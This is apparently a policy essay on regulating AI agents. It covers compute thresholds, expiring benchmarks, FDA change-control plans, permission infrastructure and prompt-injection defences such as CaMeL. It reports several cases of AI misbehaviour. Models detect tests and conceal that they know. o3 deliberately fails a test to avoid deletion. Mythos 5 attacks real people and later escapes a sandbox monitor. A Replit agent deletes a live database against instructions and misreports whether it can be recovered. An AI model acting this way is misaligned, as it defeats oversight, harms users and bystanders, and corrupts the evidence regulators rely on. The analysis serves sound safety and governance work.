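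The Commission's July 2025 guidelines address part of this problem. A smaller variant of a general-purpose model still counts as general-purpose, as Technology's Legal Edge's *European Commission publishes guidelines on obligations for general purpose AI models* (2025) explains, so the basic duties still apply. The compute threshold is still the usual starting point for deciding whether the duties for systemic risk apply as well.

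Better frameworks further weaken the link between training compute and capability. OpenAI noted in August 2024 that GPT-4's score on SWE-bench Lite, a set of 300 repairs to real software, ranged from 2.7% with an early framework to 28.3% with a later one. *Frontier AI Trends Report*, which the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) based on its tests of more than 30 systems, also treats scaffolding as a key factor in recent progress, according to techUK's *UK AI Security Institute releases inaugural Frontier AI Trends Report*. Engineers can write a better framework without training a model, so the shop could make its refund agent far more capable over a weekend without changing any number counted under Article 51.

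### The case for a first filter

The 10^25 threshold now includes some models it should exclude and excludes some it should include. The European Commission says it is meant to capture models that match or exceed the most advanced ones so far. Llama 3.1 is still above the threshold, though newer models are far more capable, while a more capable model can stay below it if it is efficient or distilled. The California Legislature anticipated this problem in *California SB 53* (2025), which states that models from smaller companies, or models behind the frontier, might later pose catastrophic risks and require another law.

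There are still good reasons to keep the threshold. A developer knows roughly how much computation it will use before training starts, because it has to reserve the chips. The law firm Pinsent Masons points out that the AI Act relies on this planning when it expects developers to know in advance that they will exceed the threshold. A regulator can therefore start asking questions before there is a model to test. It can also check the developer's figure against the chips used and how long they ran. Unlike a benchmark score, the amount of computation used in training can't be changed by a model that recognises it is being tested.

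A threshold also spares small developers from having to prove that they are harmless. The Commission estimates that training a model at the 10^25 level costs tens of millions, so a university laboratory or a start-up is unlikely to cross it by accident.

EU law also provides ways to correct the mistakes. The developer of a model above the threshold can argue, based on the model's capabilities, that it poses no systemic risk. The Commission can designate a model below the threshold, using criteria such as benchmark results and the number of business users. But the Commission must first notice the model, and a small model that anyone can download may have spread widely by then.

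The Commission can change the number without a new law. Article 51 requires it to do so when necessary, for example because algorithms improve or hardware becomes more efficient. Such an amendment, called a delegated act, takes effect unless the European Parliament or the Council objects within three months, or six if either asks for more time. California's procedure is slower. From 2027 the state's Department of Technology will advise on the scope of SB 53, according to an analysis for the California Legislature, but legislators will have to pass another bill to change it.

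Changing the threshold cannot correct both kinds of mistake at once. A higher threshold would exclude Llama 3.1 but miss more of the efficient models, while a lower one would cover those models along with many harmless ones. The threshold is therefore much more useful for deciding which developers must produce evidence first than for judging whether a model is dangerous.

### Benchmarks that expire

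Article 55 requires developers to evaluate these models using "standardised protocols and tools reflecting the state of the art". The drafters avoided naming a benchmark (a fixed set of tasks with a common scoring method), and the history of two well-known benchmarks suggests they were right.

The Center for AI Safety and Scale AI published Humanity's Last Exam, a collection of about 2,500 expert-level questions, in January 2025. The best model then scored about 8%. In November 2026, Anthropic reported that Claude Fable 5.2 scored 74.2% with tools. A rule written in early 2025 that required extra safeguards for any model scoring above 50% would have set a high threshold at the time, but within two years it would have done little to help regulators identify which leading models needed the most attention. The publishers have also issued a refined version with 1,000 questions, so regulators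 would have to amend the rule to specify which version it used.

In August 2024, OpenAI introduced SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 repair tasks that software developers had checked. GPT-4o solved 33% of them. In February 2026, OpenAI stopped relying on the benchmark because models had seen some of the problems in training. Many of the tests it audited also rejected correct repairs. An auditor who repeated the evaluation would have got much the same score and had no reason to doubt it. A rule based on SWE-bench Verified would still have applied and been easy to check after the score had lost most of its meaning.

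El Filali and Bedar contrast this with older image-recognition benchmarks, which researchers used for years. They report that Ofir Press, one of SWE-bench's creators, advises making a new benchmark so hard that the best models score between 0.1% and 10%. This gives researchers room to measure progress, but it doesn't help a regulator decide what is safe. If a chemistry test is so hard that every model fails, a regulator can't use it to tell which models could help a poisoner.

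Regulators must also decide which framework to use when testing a model. If a rule limits a model's score on a test of hacking ability, the developer could choose a weak framework and report a low score. If the rule names a framework, it becomes a design rule. A better rule would require the developer to test the model with the strongest framework it can reasonably obtain, and let the regulator repeat the test with another.

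Even then, a score may overstate or understate a model's ability. AISI's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* reports cheating in all of the institute's capability evaluations. A model that exploits a mistake in the task can appear to have an ability it lacks. A badly written task can also hide an ability the model has. El Filali and Bedar give the example of instructions that leave out a file's location, although the grading program requires the file to be there. A capable agent may then fail because it guessed the wrong location.

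### When the model suspects a test

On 2 December 2026, AISI published results from a test of a pre-release version of Claude Mythos 5.2. In 96% of cases, the model considered whether it might be in an evaluation of its alignment (whether it behaves as its developers intend). 凤凰网科技's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese news report on the findings, gives this figure. AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) presents the result alongside other signs that agents are becoming harder to oversee.

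Such suspicion used to be rare. According to *Eval Awareness is Becoming a Problem*, a talk published by the research group FAR.AI, Claude Sonnet 3.7 mentioned it in perhaps 1% or 2% of cases. The two percentages come from different tests, so they do not measure a growth rate. Constantin (2026), in *Chinese AI models are learning to detect safety tests*, reports that models from other companies, Kimi K2.6 and DeepSeek V4 Pro, can also tell when someone is evaluating them.

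A model's silence about being tested also doesn't show that it is unaware of the test. Joe O'Brien's *Evaluation Awareness* cites AISI tests in which Claude Opus 4.6 correctly identified evaluations 80% of the time but disclosed its awareness in only 2.3% of interactions. The previous model identified 72% of evaluations and disclosed its awareness in 11% of interactions.

A model that considers the possibility of a test does not necessarily behave differently, and the evidence on behaviour is mixed:

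- **Fewer shortcuts.** peralice (2026), in *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, placed Claude Fable 5.2 in an environment that tempted it to cheat. It cheated in 34% of runs, but in only 7% when an added line told it that it was in a benchmark of agent behaviour. The same line barely affected the previous version, which went from 57% to 53%. The author calls this quick experiment very tentative.
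- **Worse results in tests.** Hsu and Arnesen (2026), in *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness*, compared six models' safety decisions in tests and in similar real use. All six did *worse* in the tests. Telling a model that it was in a test made no significant difference, but telling it what the test measured improved its results, and giving it a false purpose made them worse.
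- **Deliberate failure.** O’Brien describes a chemistry test in which OpenAI's o3 found a note saying that high-scoring models would be deleted. It worked out the right answers and then submitted enough wrong ones to fail.

The first two results may be related. The line that made Fable 5.2 more honest also mentioned behaviour, so it may have worked by revealing the test's purpose.

In *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, cheema (2026) examines Anthropic's report on Mythos 5.2. Reviewers looked for internal signs that the model was aware of being tested, and judged that this awareness had shaped a substantive choice in 43% of audit transcripts, compared with 32% to 36% for earlier models. cheema objects that Anthropic says little about how the choices changed, or by how much, so readers cannot correct the test results for this effect.

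The worst case for a rule that requires a model to pass a test would be a model that always behaves well when it suspects it is being tested. If it suspected a test in 96% of runs, only the other 4% would be evidence of its ordinary behaviour. Showing a failure rate below 1 in 10,000 would then take 750,000 clean refunds instead of 30,000. Nobody has shown that any current model is this consistent, but a regulator who sees only the pass rate cannot rule it out.

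A model can also do harm because it believes it is being tested. During an AISI cybersecurity evaluation in July 2026, Claude Mythos 5 tried to attack real people unconnected to the task by tampering with software they might use. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, recreated the situation and found that the model often reasoned, without good grounds, that its targets were simulated. In other runs it attacked even though it said, when asked directly, that an attack would harm real people. They recommend that evaluators count bad behaviour in a test as important evidence even if the model's reasoning mentions a simulation. A developer should therefore not be able to excuse a failed test by saying the model knew it was being tested.

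### Properties, secret tests and real use

A rule can state the required property without specifying a test. For the refund agent, it might require the operator to show that the agent does not pay people who are owed nothing, and to explain why its test predicts what happens with real customers. OpenAI's withdrawal of SWE-bench Verified would not have affected such a rule. Its weakness is that the developer may choose a convenient test, so someone else needs the power to run a different one. Stan (2026) reports in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* that since 2 August 2026 the Commission has been able to evaluate general-purpose models itself, restrict market access and impose fines of up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million. A regulator could also publish a dated list of tests it currently accepts, and remove one without changing the rule.

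Secret test sets address the problem that models may have seen the questions in training. In 2024, researchers at Scale AI wrote new school arithmetic problems to match a widely used public set. Several families of models did worse on the new problems, which suggests that they had partly memorised the old ones, while the leading models did about as well on both. Secrecy is hard to maintain because when a model runs on its developer's servers, every question passes through them. An evaluator therefore has to keep writing new questions, and include some old ones to check that the difficulty has not changed. Even with secret questions, a model can still recognise that a situation is artificial, including one it has never met before.

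O'Brien proposes giving outside evaluators access to a model's internal activity, which may show signs of test awareness even when its answers don't. That would help evaluators judge how far to trust a passing result. But methods for reading internal activity depend on how a model works, so a rule should require access without specifying the method.

Evidence from real use avoids the artificial setting of a test. The Institute for Security and Technology's *What Anthropic's Mythos Preview Tells Us About AI Loss of Control Risk* argues for keeping pre-release tests but relying more on gradual release, live monitoring and incident handling. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* (2026) lists monitoring of internal use and simulated deployment alongside fixed tests. But some harm may happen before anyone learns from it, and the regulated company usually holds the records.

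Monitoring is also getting harder. In *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*, the technical report behind AISI's December findings, Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026) conclude that many of the properties that make it possible to monitor agents are weakening, some faster than they expected. In one experiment, AISI told models to escape from a simulated sandbox, an environment that limits what a program can reach, while a monitor checked their actions but not their written reasoning. In the weakest sandbox, according to 凤凰网科技, Mythos 5.2 escaped without triggering an alarm in 45% of the runs in which it tried, compared with under 15% for earlier models. It refused to try in 64% of runs, so it escaped unnoticed in about 16% of all runs. This was a pre-release version with its safeguards switched off. The monitor caught nearly all the escapes that needed the most complicated steps.

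Reading the model's reasoning would also help, but models can now do more of it without writing it down. Without writing out any working, GPT-6 Astra solved mathematics problems that would take a strong student about 40 minutes, while the limit for earlier models was about six minutes. A monitoring requirement that relied on written reasoning could lose much of its value with the next model, even if the developer kept every log.

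Tests and real use are more informative together than separately. Hsu and Arnesen say OpenAI has begun to directly track the gap between test results and real use. A regulator could require developers to report that gap for comparable decisions and replace any test whose results stop matching what agents do in use.

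## Medical device approvals that cover future changes

Test results and approvals apply only to the version tested. Medical device regulators faced this problem before AI agents existed, because manufacturers want to improve their software after it goes on sale, and any change could harm a patient.

In the United States, the maker of an approved device needs a new review by the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) before making a change that could significantly affect safety or effectiveness. The maker decides whether a change is that significant. If it is, hospitals keep using the old version during the review. A maker that skips the review is selling a device that the approval no longer covers. If the maker judges the change to be minor, it records the change in its own files and can proceed without prior outside review. A company that retrains an AI model every few months would face this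 decision each time, and might leave a known weakness in place to avoid another review.

FDA's solution is the predetermined change control plan, in which the maker submits planned changes together with the device and FDA authorises both at once. FDA proposed the idea in 2019, and the first plans appeared as early as 2020, according to Covington's *FDA Releases Highly Anticipated Discussion Paper on Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026). Congress put plans into law in December 2022, and FDA finished its guidance two years later, when it had several years of plans to learn from. This sequence is close to the one Schuett and colleagues recommend for AI developers.

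### What a plan contains

The 2022 provision, *Title 21—Food and Drugs § 360e–4* of the U.S. Code, lets a manufacturer make any change consistent with its authorised plan without a new submission. The device must be safe and effective without the planned changes, so a manufacturer cannot get an unsafe or ineffective device approved by promising to improve it.

Many devices reach the US market because their makers show that they are substantially equivalent to a device already on sale, called the predicate. If the predicate has a change plan, a competitor may compare its product only with the version FDA reviewed, before any changes under the plan. Without this added safeguard, a series of updates that FDA had never examined could become the standard for the next product.

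FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2024) divides a plan into three parts, which the current edition, from August 2025, keeps. One part, the description of modifications, lists the maker's planned changes. FDA recommends limiting the list to a few specific changes that the maker can test. The maker also states how often it expects to update the device, whether software will make the changes automatically, and whether every hospital will get the same version.

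The modification protocol describes how the maker will collect data, retrain the model, measure its performance against pass marks the maker has set in advance, and release the update. In the impact assessment, the maker weighs the benefits and risks of the changes and explains how the tests will control the risks.

Planned changes must stay within the device's intended use, and changing the plan generally requires a new submission. If a maker departs from its plan, the device is generally "adulterated" and "misbranded" under the law, and FDA can seek to have it seized. The maker proposes the plan, which combines a process-based requirement with outcome-based pass marks, and FDA accepts or rejects it.

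### A permitted change and a forbidden one

One of FDA's hypothetical examples is software that monitors intensive care patients' heart signals, blood pressure and blood oxygen, and sounds an alarm when a patient becomes unstable. The maker plans to retrain the model to reduce false alarms while keeping its sensitivity (the share of real emergencies it detects) within a fixed margin of the original's. FDA leaves the numbers blank, so suppose the original sensitivity is 92% and the margin is two percentage points.

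The maker retrains the model and tests it as the protocol prescribes. False alarms fall significantly, and the results show with enough statistical confidence that sensitivity is above 90%. The maker updates the labelling, informs hospitals, keeps the records and releases the new version without asking FDA again.

In FDA's second scenario, the retrained model is no better at either task but can now predict instability before it begins. The maker wants to advertise this ability but must first file a new submission, because the plan covered neither the claim nor a way to test it. Such a warning might lead doctors to treat a patient who still looks stable, and nobody has tested how often that would be a mistake.

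The margin in this example is measured from the original device. If the maker compared each update only with the previous version, five updates could each lose two percentage points and still pass, reducing sensitivity from 92% to 82%.

FDA's other examples apply the same distinction:

| Device | Change the plan covers | Change that needs a new submission |
|---|---|---|
| Software that analyses images of skin lesions for doctors | Use on more smartphones whose cameras meet a stated minimum | Use with a heat-sensing camera, or directly by patients |
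| Software that recommends ventilator settings | Retraining for patients with a particular condition | The same retraining, checked against a different reference standard from the one in the protocol |
| Software that flags misplaced feeding tubes on chest X-rays | Retraining to detect more of them | Detecting collapsed lungs on the same X-rays |

The maker of the retrained ventilator model has replaced the evidence FDA agreed to accept, so FDA has to review the new evidence even if the model works well.

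Fibresolve, which helps doctors diagnose the lung-scarring disease idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis, has already been through this process. *Paired Validation of a Multimodal Vision-Transformer System* describes an update under the plan that FDA had authorised with the original device. The new version had to meet the original targets for sensitivity and specificity (the share of people without the disease whom it correctly identifies). The developers used a locked test set that shared no patients with the training data, and checked that the new version was not worse than the previous one for particular groups of patients.

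A fixed pass mark offers less protection if the maker can keep testing new versions. Suppose a maker tests 20 retrained versions, all slightly worse than the plan allows, and each has a 2.5% chance of passing by luck. If the tests are independent, there is about a 40% chance that at least one version will pass. A plan can guard against this by limiting the number of attempts or requiring new test data for each one.

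### How common plans are, and what outsiders can see

In 2024, the FDA authorised 168 devices that use machine learning, and 28 of them (16.7%) had a plan for future changes. More than half of the 28 were in radiology, according to *Machine Learning-Enabled Medical Devices Authorized by the US Food and Drug Administration*. *Scaling medical device regulatory science using large language models* reports that more than 1,247 AI devices had been authorised by mid-2025, so those with plans are probably still a small minority.

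FDA recommends that public summaries describe the planned changes, the tests and the criteria for passing them, apart from trade secrets. Fewer than half of the summaries for the 2024 devices gave the sex, race or ethnicity of the patients in the data. A hospital cannot judge from the other summaries how well the original device, let alone a retrained version, was tested on patients like its own.

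FDA sees the plan in advance but not each update. When the maker next applies for authorisation, it summarises the changes it has made, and FDA does not intend to review again whether they were adequate. Inspectors can still check the maker's records. These counts do not show whether plans make patients safer. To find out, researchers would have to compare injuries and missed diagnoses among similar devices with and without plans, including harm from delayed improvements.

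### "Substantial modification" in the EU

The EU's AI Act takes a similar approach to high-risk systems in general. Under Article 43(4), a system that has passed its conformity assessment needs a new one after a "substantial modification". The Act defines this as a change that the provider did not foresee or plan in the original assessment, and that affects compliance with the essential requirements or alters the intended purpose. For systems that continue to learn after release, changes that the provider determined in advance and documented do not count as substantial modifications. The documentation must describe these changes in detail and explain how the system will continue to comply.

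*Regulating radiology AI medical devices that evolve in their lifecycle* (2024) contrasts this general law with the American practice of leaving such decisions to each sector's agency. For agents, the more important difference is who checks the plan. The FDA has to accept a maker's planned changes and tests before the maker can use them. Under the AI Act, most providers of high-risk systems assess their own systems, although an independent body normally reviews AI in medical devices. The provider of a recruitment agent could therefore write "replacement of the model by a newer version" into its documentation and decide for itself that its tests were good enough.

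The explicit exemption also may not apply when a developer replaces an agent's model, because that alone does not make the agent "continue to learn". The developer would then have to rely on the definition, which excludes planned changes to any system. The harmonised standard on conformity assessment, still in development, could settle how specific such a plan must be.

The rule also applies to customers, so a company that substantially modifies a high-risk agent it has bought takes on the provider's duties. Connecting the agent to a new database or payment account might count as a substantial modification if the original assessment did not allow for it and the connection affects compliance.

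### When another company supplies the model

On 18 August 2026, FDA published a discussion paper, *Considerations for the Regulation of Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices*, on how to regulate devices built on models like those inside chatbots and agents. The paper is neither guidance nor a proposal to change policy. Innolitics' *FDA Releases Generative AI Medical Device Discussion Paper* (2026) quotes FDA's view that evaluation should cover the finished device as patients or doctors will use it, "not the foundation model standing alone".

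This approach suits a planned change of model. Before approval, the maker would test the device on abilities such as recognising an emergency, calculating a dose or staying within its permitted scope. It would repeat the tests after replacing the model. A change control plan is one way to arrange these tests in advance. A similar plan for the shop's refund agent could set a maximum number of errors on a fixed set of fraudulent and genuine claims. The set would need enough claims to detect rare failures.

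The design of the device can make such a change less risky. In December 2025, FDA cleared a product from UpDoc that uses a language model under a doctor's supervision. Innolitics, which sells regulatory advice, describes the product as a conversational interface around a fixed protocol. A new model in a product like this could misunderstand what a patient says, but it could not change the protocol.

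A plan works less well when the supplier changes the model without telling the device maker. *Regulating a Moving Target* (Lenz, 2026) points out that a design change triggers new verification under FDA's quality rules, but a generative device's performance can drift without a design change. A maker unaware of a change cannot start the plan's protocol. FDA has asked for advice on contracts and technical controls that would reveal such changes.

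Innolitics suggests repeating a standard test every night. The test could show that the device's answers had changed, but only on the questions it includes, and patients might already have used the altered device. Innolitics also advises device makers to negotiate a fixed model version and advance notice of changes.

Staying on a fixed model version only postpones the problem. Anthropic gives 60 days' notice before it retires a model, but FDA's target for the usual equivalence review is 90 days, not counting time spent waiting for the device maker's answers. A maker could therefore lose its model before FDA had approved the replacement, unless it had a plan that let it switch in time and the replacement passed the plan's tests.

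FDA has also raised the possibility of a confidential file in which a model's developer would describe the model and promise to announce updates. Device makers could refer to the file in their applications with the developer's permission. The file would be voluntary, and FDA acknowledges that developers have "limited incentive to disclose". A regulator could instead refuse to approve a device unless its maker had a contractual right to notice of model updates, which would put pressure on developers that want medical customers to agree to this.

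### New tools and open-ended purposes

An agent can gain new powers without any change to its model. Suppose a hospital's agent reads laboratory results and suggests further tests, and its maker then connects it to the ordering system so that it can order them. The model would score the same on the old questions, but its mistakes would now lead directly to unnecessary blood draws and charges. The feeding-tube software that learned to detect collapsed lungs raised the same problem, because good results on one task did not entitle the maker to add another.

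FDA's proposed risk scale would reflect this change because it combines how independently a device acts with how much harm a wrong output could do. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *Chamber Comments on FDA's Generative AI Medical Device Framework* (2026) supports this approach but recommends refining it. A plan could allow changes that leave the device where it is on both measures and require a new review for any change that moves it up on either. FDA also suggests testing whether agents notice errors in their tools and stop for a person's approval before taking irreversible actions. But Covington notes that FDA has not proposed a separate framework for agents.

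Burugupalli, Matos-Filipe and colleagues (2026), in *VITAL*, looked for more specific rules on agents in drug development and clinical trials. They found that existing guidance sets no minimum requirements for limiting an agent's autonomy, controlling its tool permissions or managing changes in how it coordinates its work. They propose judging risk by everything an agent could plausibly reach through its tools, credentials and network connections if a control failed, not just by what its normal workflow allows. Assessors would then count the connection to the ordering system as a risk even if the maker had instructed the agent never to use it. Most of the researchers work for companies that develop drugs, run trials or sell AI computing. They have not yet shown that different assessors using this method would reach the same result.

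The hardest case is a general assistant that answers medical questions, writes letters and books travel, because a plan must stay within a device's intended use and the assistant has none. Even a device with a narrow intended use can move beyond it during a conversation. Arnold & Porter's *FDA Seeks Public Feedback on Regulatory Approach for Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026) describes how a tool might begin with general information and gradually start directing the patient's decisions. FDA's suggested tests would include long conversations and deliberate attempts to push a device beyond its scope. These tests can help keep a device within its scope once that scope is defined, but FDA has not settled which general-purpose functions count as medical devices.

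### Who should judge an update

Marking open-ended answers takes doctors many hours, so some device makers want another language model to do it. Innolitics favours having doctors mark 1,000 reports instead of 10,000 and using their marks to train a model to mark the rest. FDA's discussion paper would require such a model to be as independent as a human expert.

Independence is harder to preserve if the same judge also helps to choose the update. A maker might train several versions, keep the one with the highest scores, and then cite those scores as evidence that it is safe. That version may only be the best at getting high scores from that judge. *When evaluation becomes intervention in clinical AI* (2026) points out that FDA's guidance on plans sets no validation thresholds for these judges, and that the discussion paper does not settle what evidence an update chosen by a judge would need.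 The 2026 paper proposes a separate clinical evaluation under the plan's protocol, but acknowledges that nobody has tested whether this is feasible or useful.

FDA is also considering whether to accept more uncertainty before approval in return for closer monitoring afterwards. Innolitics supports this because a study before approval examines a single version, while monitoring can detect failures that nobody predicted. Lenz doubts that FDA will do this, since it has been reluctant to do so for other devices. Patients would also bear more of the risk while the evidence accumulated.

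RAPS's *GenAI* reports that FDA received more than 500 comments on the paper and that their advice varied widely. Covington expects that formal policy could take months or years. Until then, FDA will have to decide device by device what a plan may cover, as it did in 2020.

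## Permissions enforced outside the model

A hospital that connects an agent to its ordering system can limit which tests the agent may order and for which patients, without knowing anything about the model. Stockbrokers similarly check each order before it reaches an exchange. Companies already have most of the technology they need to restrict AI agents this way, because they use it to control what employees and ordinary software can access.

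### One refund, from request to log entry

Suppose a customer, Ana, asks the online shop to refund €60 for a broken kettle. Jonas, who manages customer service, has authorised the refund agent to handle such requests.

The agent first needs an identity of its own. The shop registers it separately from any employee, and an identity service gives it a cryptographic key when it starts. SPIFFE, a common framework for this, works for any program on a company's servers. The usual shortcut is to give the agent an employee's log-in. According to the OpenID Foundation's *Response to NIST Request for Information Regarding Security Considerations for Artificial Intelligence* (2026), private equity firms have let AI assistants study planned mergers under a partner's log-in, and insurers have let agents decide claims while logged in as human adjusters. If one of those decisions is wrong, the insurer cannot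 tell from its records whether a person or an agent made it.

Next, the agent needs permission for this particular refund. It asks the shop's authorisation server for a token, which might contain the following:

| Field | Value |
|---|---|
| Agent | Refund agent |
| Acting for | Jonas |
| Valid at | The payment service only |
| Permitted action | One refund on order 4471, up to €60 |
| Expires | In five minutes |

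Traditional OAuth tokens are less precise and might just permit "refunds". NIST's *Back to the Future*, an August 2026 blog post on agent identity, points to Rich Authorization Requests, a newer extension that allows more precise permissions. The short lifetime matters because many tokens work for anyone who holds them. Members of the OpenID Foundation have seen companies store agent tokens that last four months, which gives a thief about 35,000 times as long to use one as a five-minute token would. The foundation recommends lifetimes of minutes for most tasks. Another extension, DPoP, ties a token to a private key, so a thief who copies only the token cannot use it.

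The authorisation server should take the €60 figure from the price in the order database and must not rely on the agent for it. If a fraudster had persuaded the agent to ask for €600, a server that relied on the agent would issue a token for €600, and the later checks might accept it.

The framework then sends the refund request and the token to the payment service. The payment service verifies the token and queries a separate policy program, which approves or rejects the refund. The policy program can check facts that the token does not contain, such as whether the shop has already refunded this order and how much the agent has paid out today. If the policy program does not respond, the payment service should refuse the refund.

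Finally, the payment service records the time, the agent, Jonas's name, the order, the amount and the decision. It keeps this log itself because an agent might leave out or misdescribe its own actions.

### What a new model or framework changes

If the shop replaces the model, the payment service still receives the same fields and applies the same rules. The model never receives the key or the token, because the framework adds them after the model outputs a tool call.

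Replacing the framework takes more work because the shop has to register the new software with the identity service and connect it to the authorisation server. A new version of MCP may also change how the agent obtains its token. But the payment service still needs to check who is making the request, on whose behalf, for what action, and when the permission expires. A regulation can require these checks without specifying the format of the information.

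If the shop replaces the model behind its "refund agent", the agent may behave differently, but the log will still show the same identity. Two agents built on the same model can also behave differently if they have different instructions, and the OpenID Foundation finds that current systems have no standard way to show this. The shop should therefore log the versions of the model, framework and instructions, but base permissions on the task.

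### NIST's identity project

In February 2026 Booth and colleagues at NIST proposed a project to show companies how to apply existing identity standards to agents. It would cover identifying agents, authorising them, linking them to the people they act for, logging what they do, and tracking where their data came from. The project would produce a practice guide with working examples built from commercial products. *Advancing Standards for Agent Identity* (Galluzzo, 2026) reports that the proposal received more than 600 formal responses.

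Some of the proposal's questions are hard to answer. Security engineers try to give a program only the permissions it needs, but nobody can list these in advance for an agent that chooses its own steps. An agent can also combine data it is allowed to read and reveal something the user may have no right to know. For example, an office agent might work out that a colleague is ill from the staff calendar and the pharmacy receipts in the expenses system.

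The August post, which draws on the responses, warns that early users of agents are repeating mistakes that companies made with earlier software, such as sharing log-ins, relying on long-lived keys and granting access too broadly. In September, NIST (2026) finalised its guidelines on protecting access tokens. The second post in the series, *Design Tenets for Agent Identity Management Systems* (Booth, 2026), followed in October.

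To see whether a principle depends on a protocol, a drafter can delete the protocol's name and check whether the sentence still makes sense. Most of the advice in the August post passes:

| Principle | Technology NIST mentions | Makes sense without it? |
|---|---|---|
| Give each agent its own identity, tied to the person or system that operates it | SPIFFE, OAuth 2.0 | Yes |
| Issue narrow credentials that work only at the intended service | OAuth 2.0, JSON Web Tokens | Yes |
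| Make a stolen token useless to the thief | DPoP | Yes |
| Reduce permissions each time one agent passes them to another | Transaction Tokens | Yes |
| Let a separate policy service decide on access | AuthZEN | Yes |
| Do not use elicitation to collect passwords | MCP | No, because elicitation is a feature of MCP |

Even the last principle could outlast MCP if it read "an agent may not ask a user for a password". A law could state all six principles this way and leave the names of protocols to guidance that NIST can revise.

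The project will at first cover only agents inside companies, which control both the agents and the systems they reach. It leaves out agents from untrusted outside sources. Even large organisations with strong security are at an early stage. Doug Cossa, a US intelligence official, said in August that the government had no unified system for identifying agents across agencies, according to PYMNTS's *US Intelligence Chief Calls for Digital IDs for AI Agents* (2026).

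### Agents that delegate to other agents

Suppose Ana's personal assistant agent contacts the shop's refund agent. The refund agent asks a delivery company's agent whether the kettle arrived damaged, and that agent asks a fourth agent to search the warehouse photographs. The photograph archive may see only the fourth agent's request. The OpenID Foundation explains that current token formats do not cleanly represent such a chain, so the archive cannot tell that the request began with Ana.

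Each agent should also pass on less authority than it has. The delivery company's agent needs to read only one delivery record, but if the refund agent forwards its own token, the delivery company's agent may also be able to issue a refund. The opposite problem arises when an agent with broad access works for someone with little. A customer who cannot open the staff database might persuade an agent to open it, and the database would check only the agent's credential, which is valid. Security engineers call such an agent a confused deputy.

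Inside one company, an agent can exchange its token for one with narrower permissions before it delegates a task. Transaction Tokens, which are still in development, would also carry the original context from step to step. Between companies, the delivery firm must decide whether to trust a token from the shop's server. The OpenID Foundation recommends networks in which organisations vouch for one another with signed records, and cites its own OpenID Federation standard as an example. Someone would have to run such a network and decide which organisations to exclude, as browser makers decide which certificate issuers to reject.

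Better tokens would still not settle what Jonas agreed to. He authorised the agent to handle refunds, but may not have expected it to send Ana's details to another company's agent. Booth and colleagues ask how an agent might convey the intent of its actions. A token can carry a statement of intent, but the service that receives it cannot check whether the statement is true.

A regulator could require the last service in a chain to refuse payments, deletions and disclosures of personal data unless it can identify the person who started the request. With today's standards, operators would have to keep their chains short to comply.

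### Rules that follow the data

Permissions determine whether an agent can send e-mail, but they may not stop it from e-mailing the customer list to a stranger. An attacker could cause this through prompt injection, which means hiding instructions in material the agent will read, such as a web page or a customer's message. The model may then follow the instructions as if they came from its user.

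*Defeating Prompt Injections by Design* (Debenedetti et al., 2025) describes CaMeL, a system designed to prevent this by separating trusted instructions from untrusted data and controlling where data can go. Suppose a shop employee writes, "Send the damage report on order 4471 to the customer."

1. One model reads only the employee's request. It writes a short program that finds the report, looks up the customer's address and sends the report there.
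2. A second model, which has no tools, reads untrusted text such as customers' messages and extracts the facts that the program needs.
3. Conventional software runs the program and labels each piece of data with its source and the people who may see it.
4. Before each tool call, the same software compares the labels with rules that the shop has written in advance.

If a customer's message tells the agent to copy the report to a stranger, nothing happens, because the program has no such step. An attacker might instead trick the second model into extracting a false address. The label would show that the address came from a message, not the order database, and a rule could block the e-mail or require the employee to confirm it.

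The researchers tested CaMeL on AgentDojo, a set of office, banking, travel and messaging tasks with planted attacks. It completed 77% of the tasks with provable security, compared with 84% for an undefended agent. "Provable" here means that hidden instructions cannot break the rules, provided the software works correctly. If the shop writes a rule that lets reports go to any address, CaMeL will not stop a report from going to an attacker.

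The method is also awkward when the plan depends on what the agent reads. The refund agent takes its requests from customers, whom the shop cannot trust, so the plan would have to come from the shop's refund policy. For example, one step might always refund the card used for the order, regardless of what the customer writes.

*A Three-Layer Probabilistic Assume-Guarantee Architecture Is Structurally Required for Safe LLM Agent* (Bensalem, Dong and colleagues, 2026) describes VeriGuard, which reduced successful attacks almost to zero by verifying its rules in advance and monitoring the agent as it ran. Agent-C enforces rules about the order of actions, such as checking a customer's identity before paying, and did so with no violations in retail and airline tests.

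In January 2026, Foerster and colleagues extended CaMeL's approach to agents that operate a computer through its screen. In *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too*, the trusted model writes a complete plan, including alternative branches, before the agent sees the screen. The system kept up to 57% of the performance of leading models on a set of computer tasks, a much larger loss than on AgentDojo. An attacker who controls what appears on the screen may still steer the agent into the wrong branch of a legitimate plan.

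A law that required CaMeL would be a design rule. A drafter could instead require the property CaMeL is meant to enforce: "Text from an unverified source may not determine who receives a payment or personal data, unless a named employee approves." Whichever framework the shop used, an auditor could test compliance by placing harmless instructions in a customer message and checking where the data went.

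### Replit's deleted database

In July 2025 Jason Lemkin, founder of the software community SaaStr, was building an application with a coding agent from Replit. He had repeatedly told the agent not to change anything without his permission. On the ninth day it deleted the application's live database, which held records on more than 1,200 executives and almost 1,200 companies. The agent then reported that it could not restore the data, but Lemkin recovered them.

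Lemkin's instructions were only text in the agent's prompt, and no software outside the model enforced them. The agent also had a credential that worked on the live database. If its credential had worked only on a test copy, the same command would have destroyed only the copy. The database could have refused to delete whole tables without Lemkin's separate approval. A distinct identity and a good log would have helped explain the deletion but not prevent it. CaMeL's defence against hidden instructions would not have prevented it either, because there was no attacker.

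Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, said the deletion should never have been possible, and the company began automatically separating test databases from live ones. This separation works with any model Replit might use. But it would not have stopped the agent from inventing thousands of user records earlier in the project, or from giving Lemkin false information about the recovery.

An agent's work cannot be kept entirely separate from the live database, because finished changes eventually have to reach it. Replit's customers still have to decide which of those changes an agent may make, and permission to add a column need not include permission to delete a table. Deletion is easy to control this way because a database can detect the command regardless of why the agent sent it.

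### Harm that permissions miss

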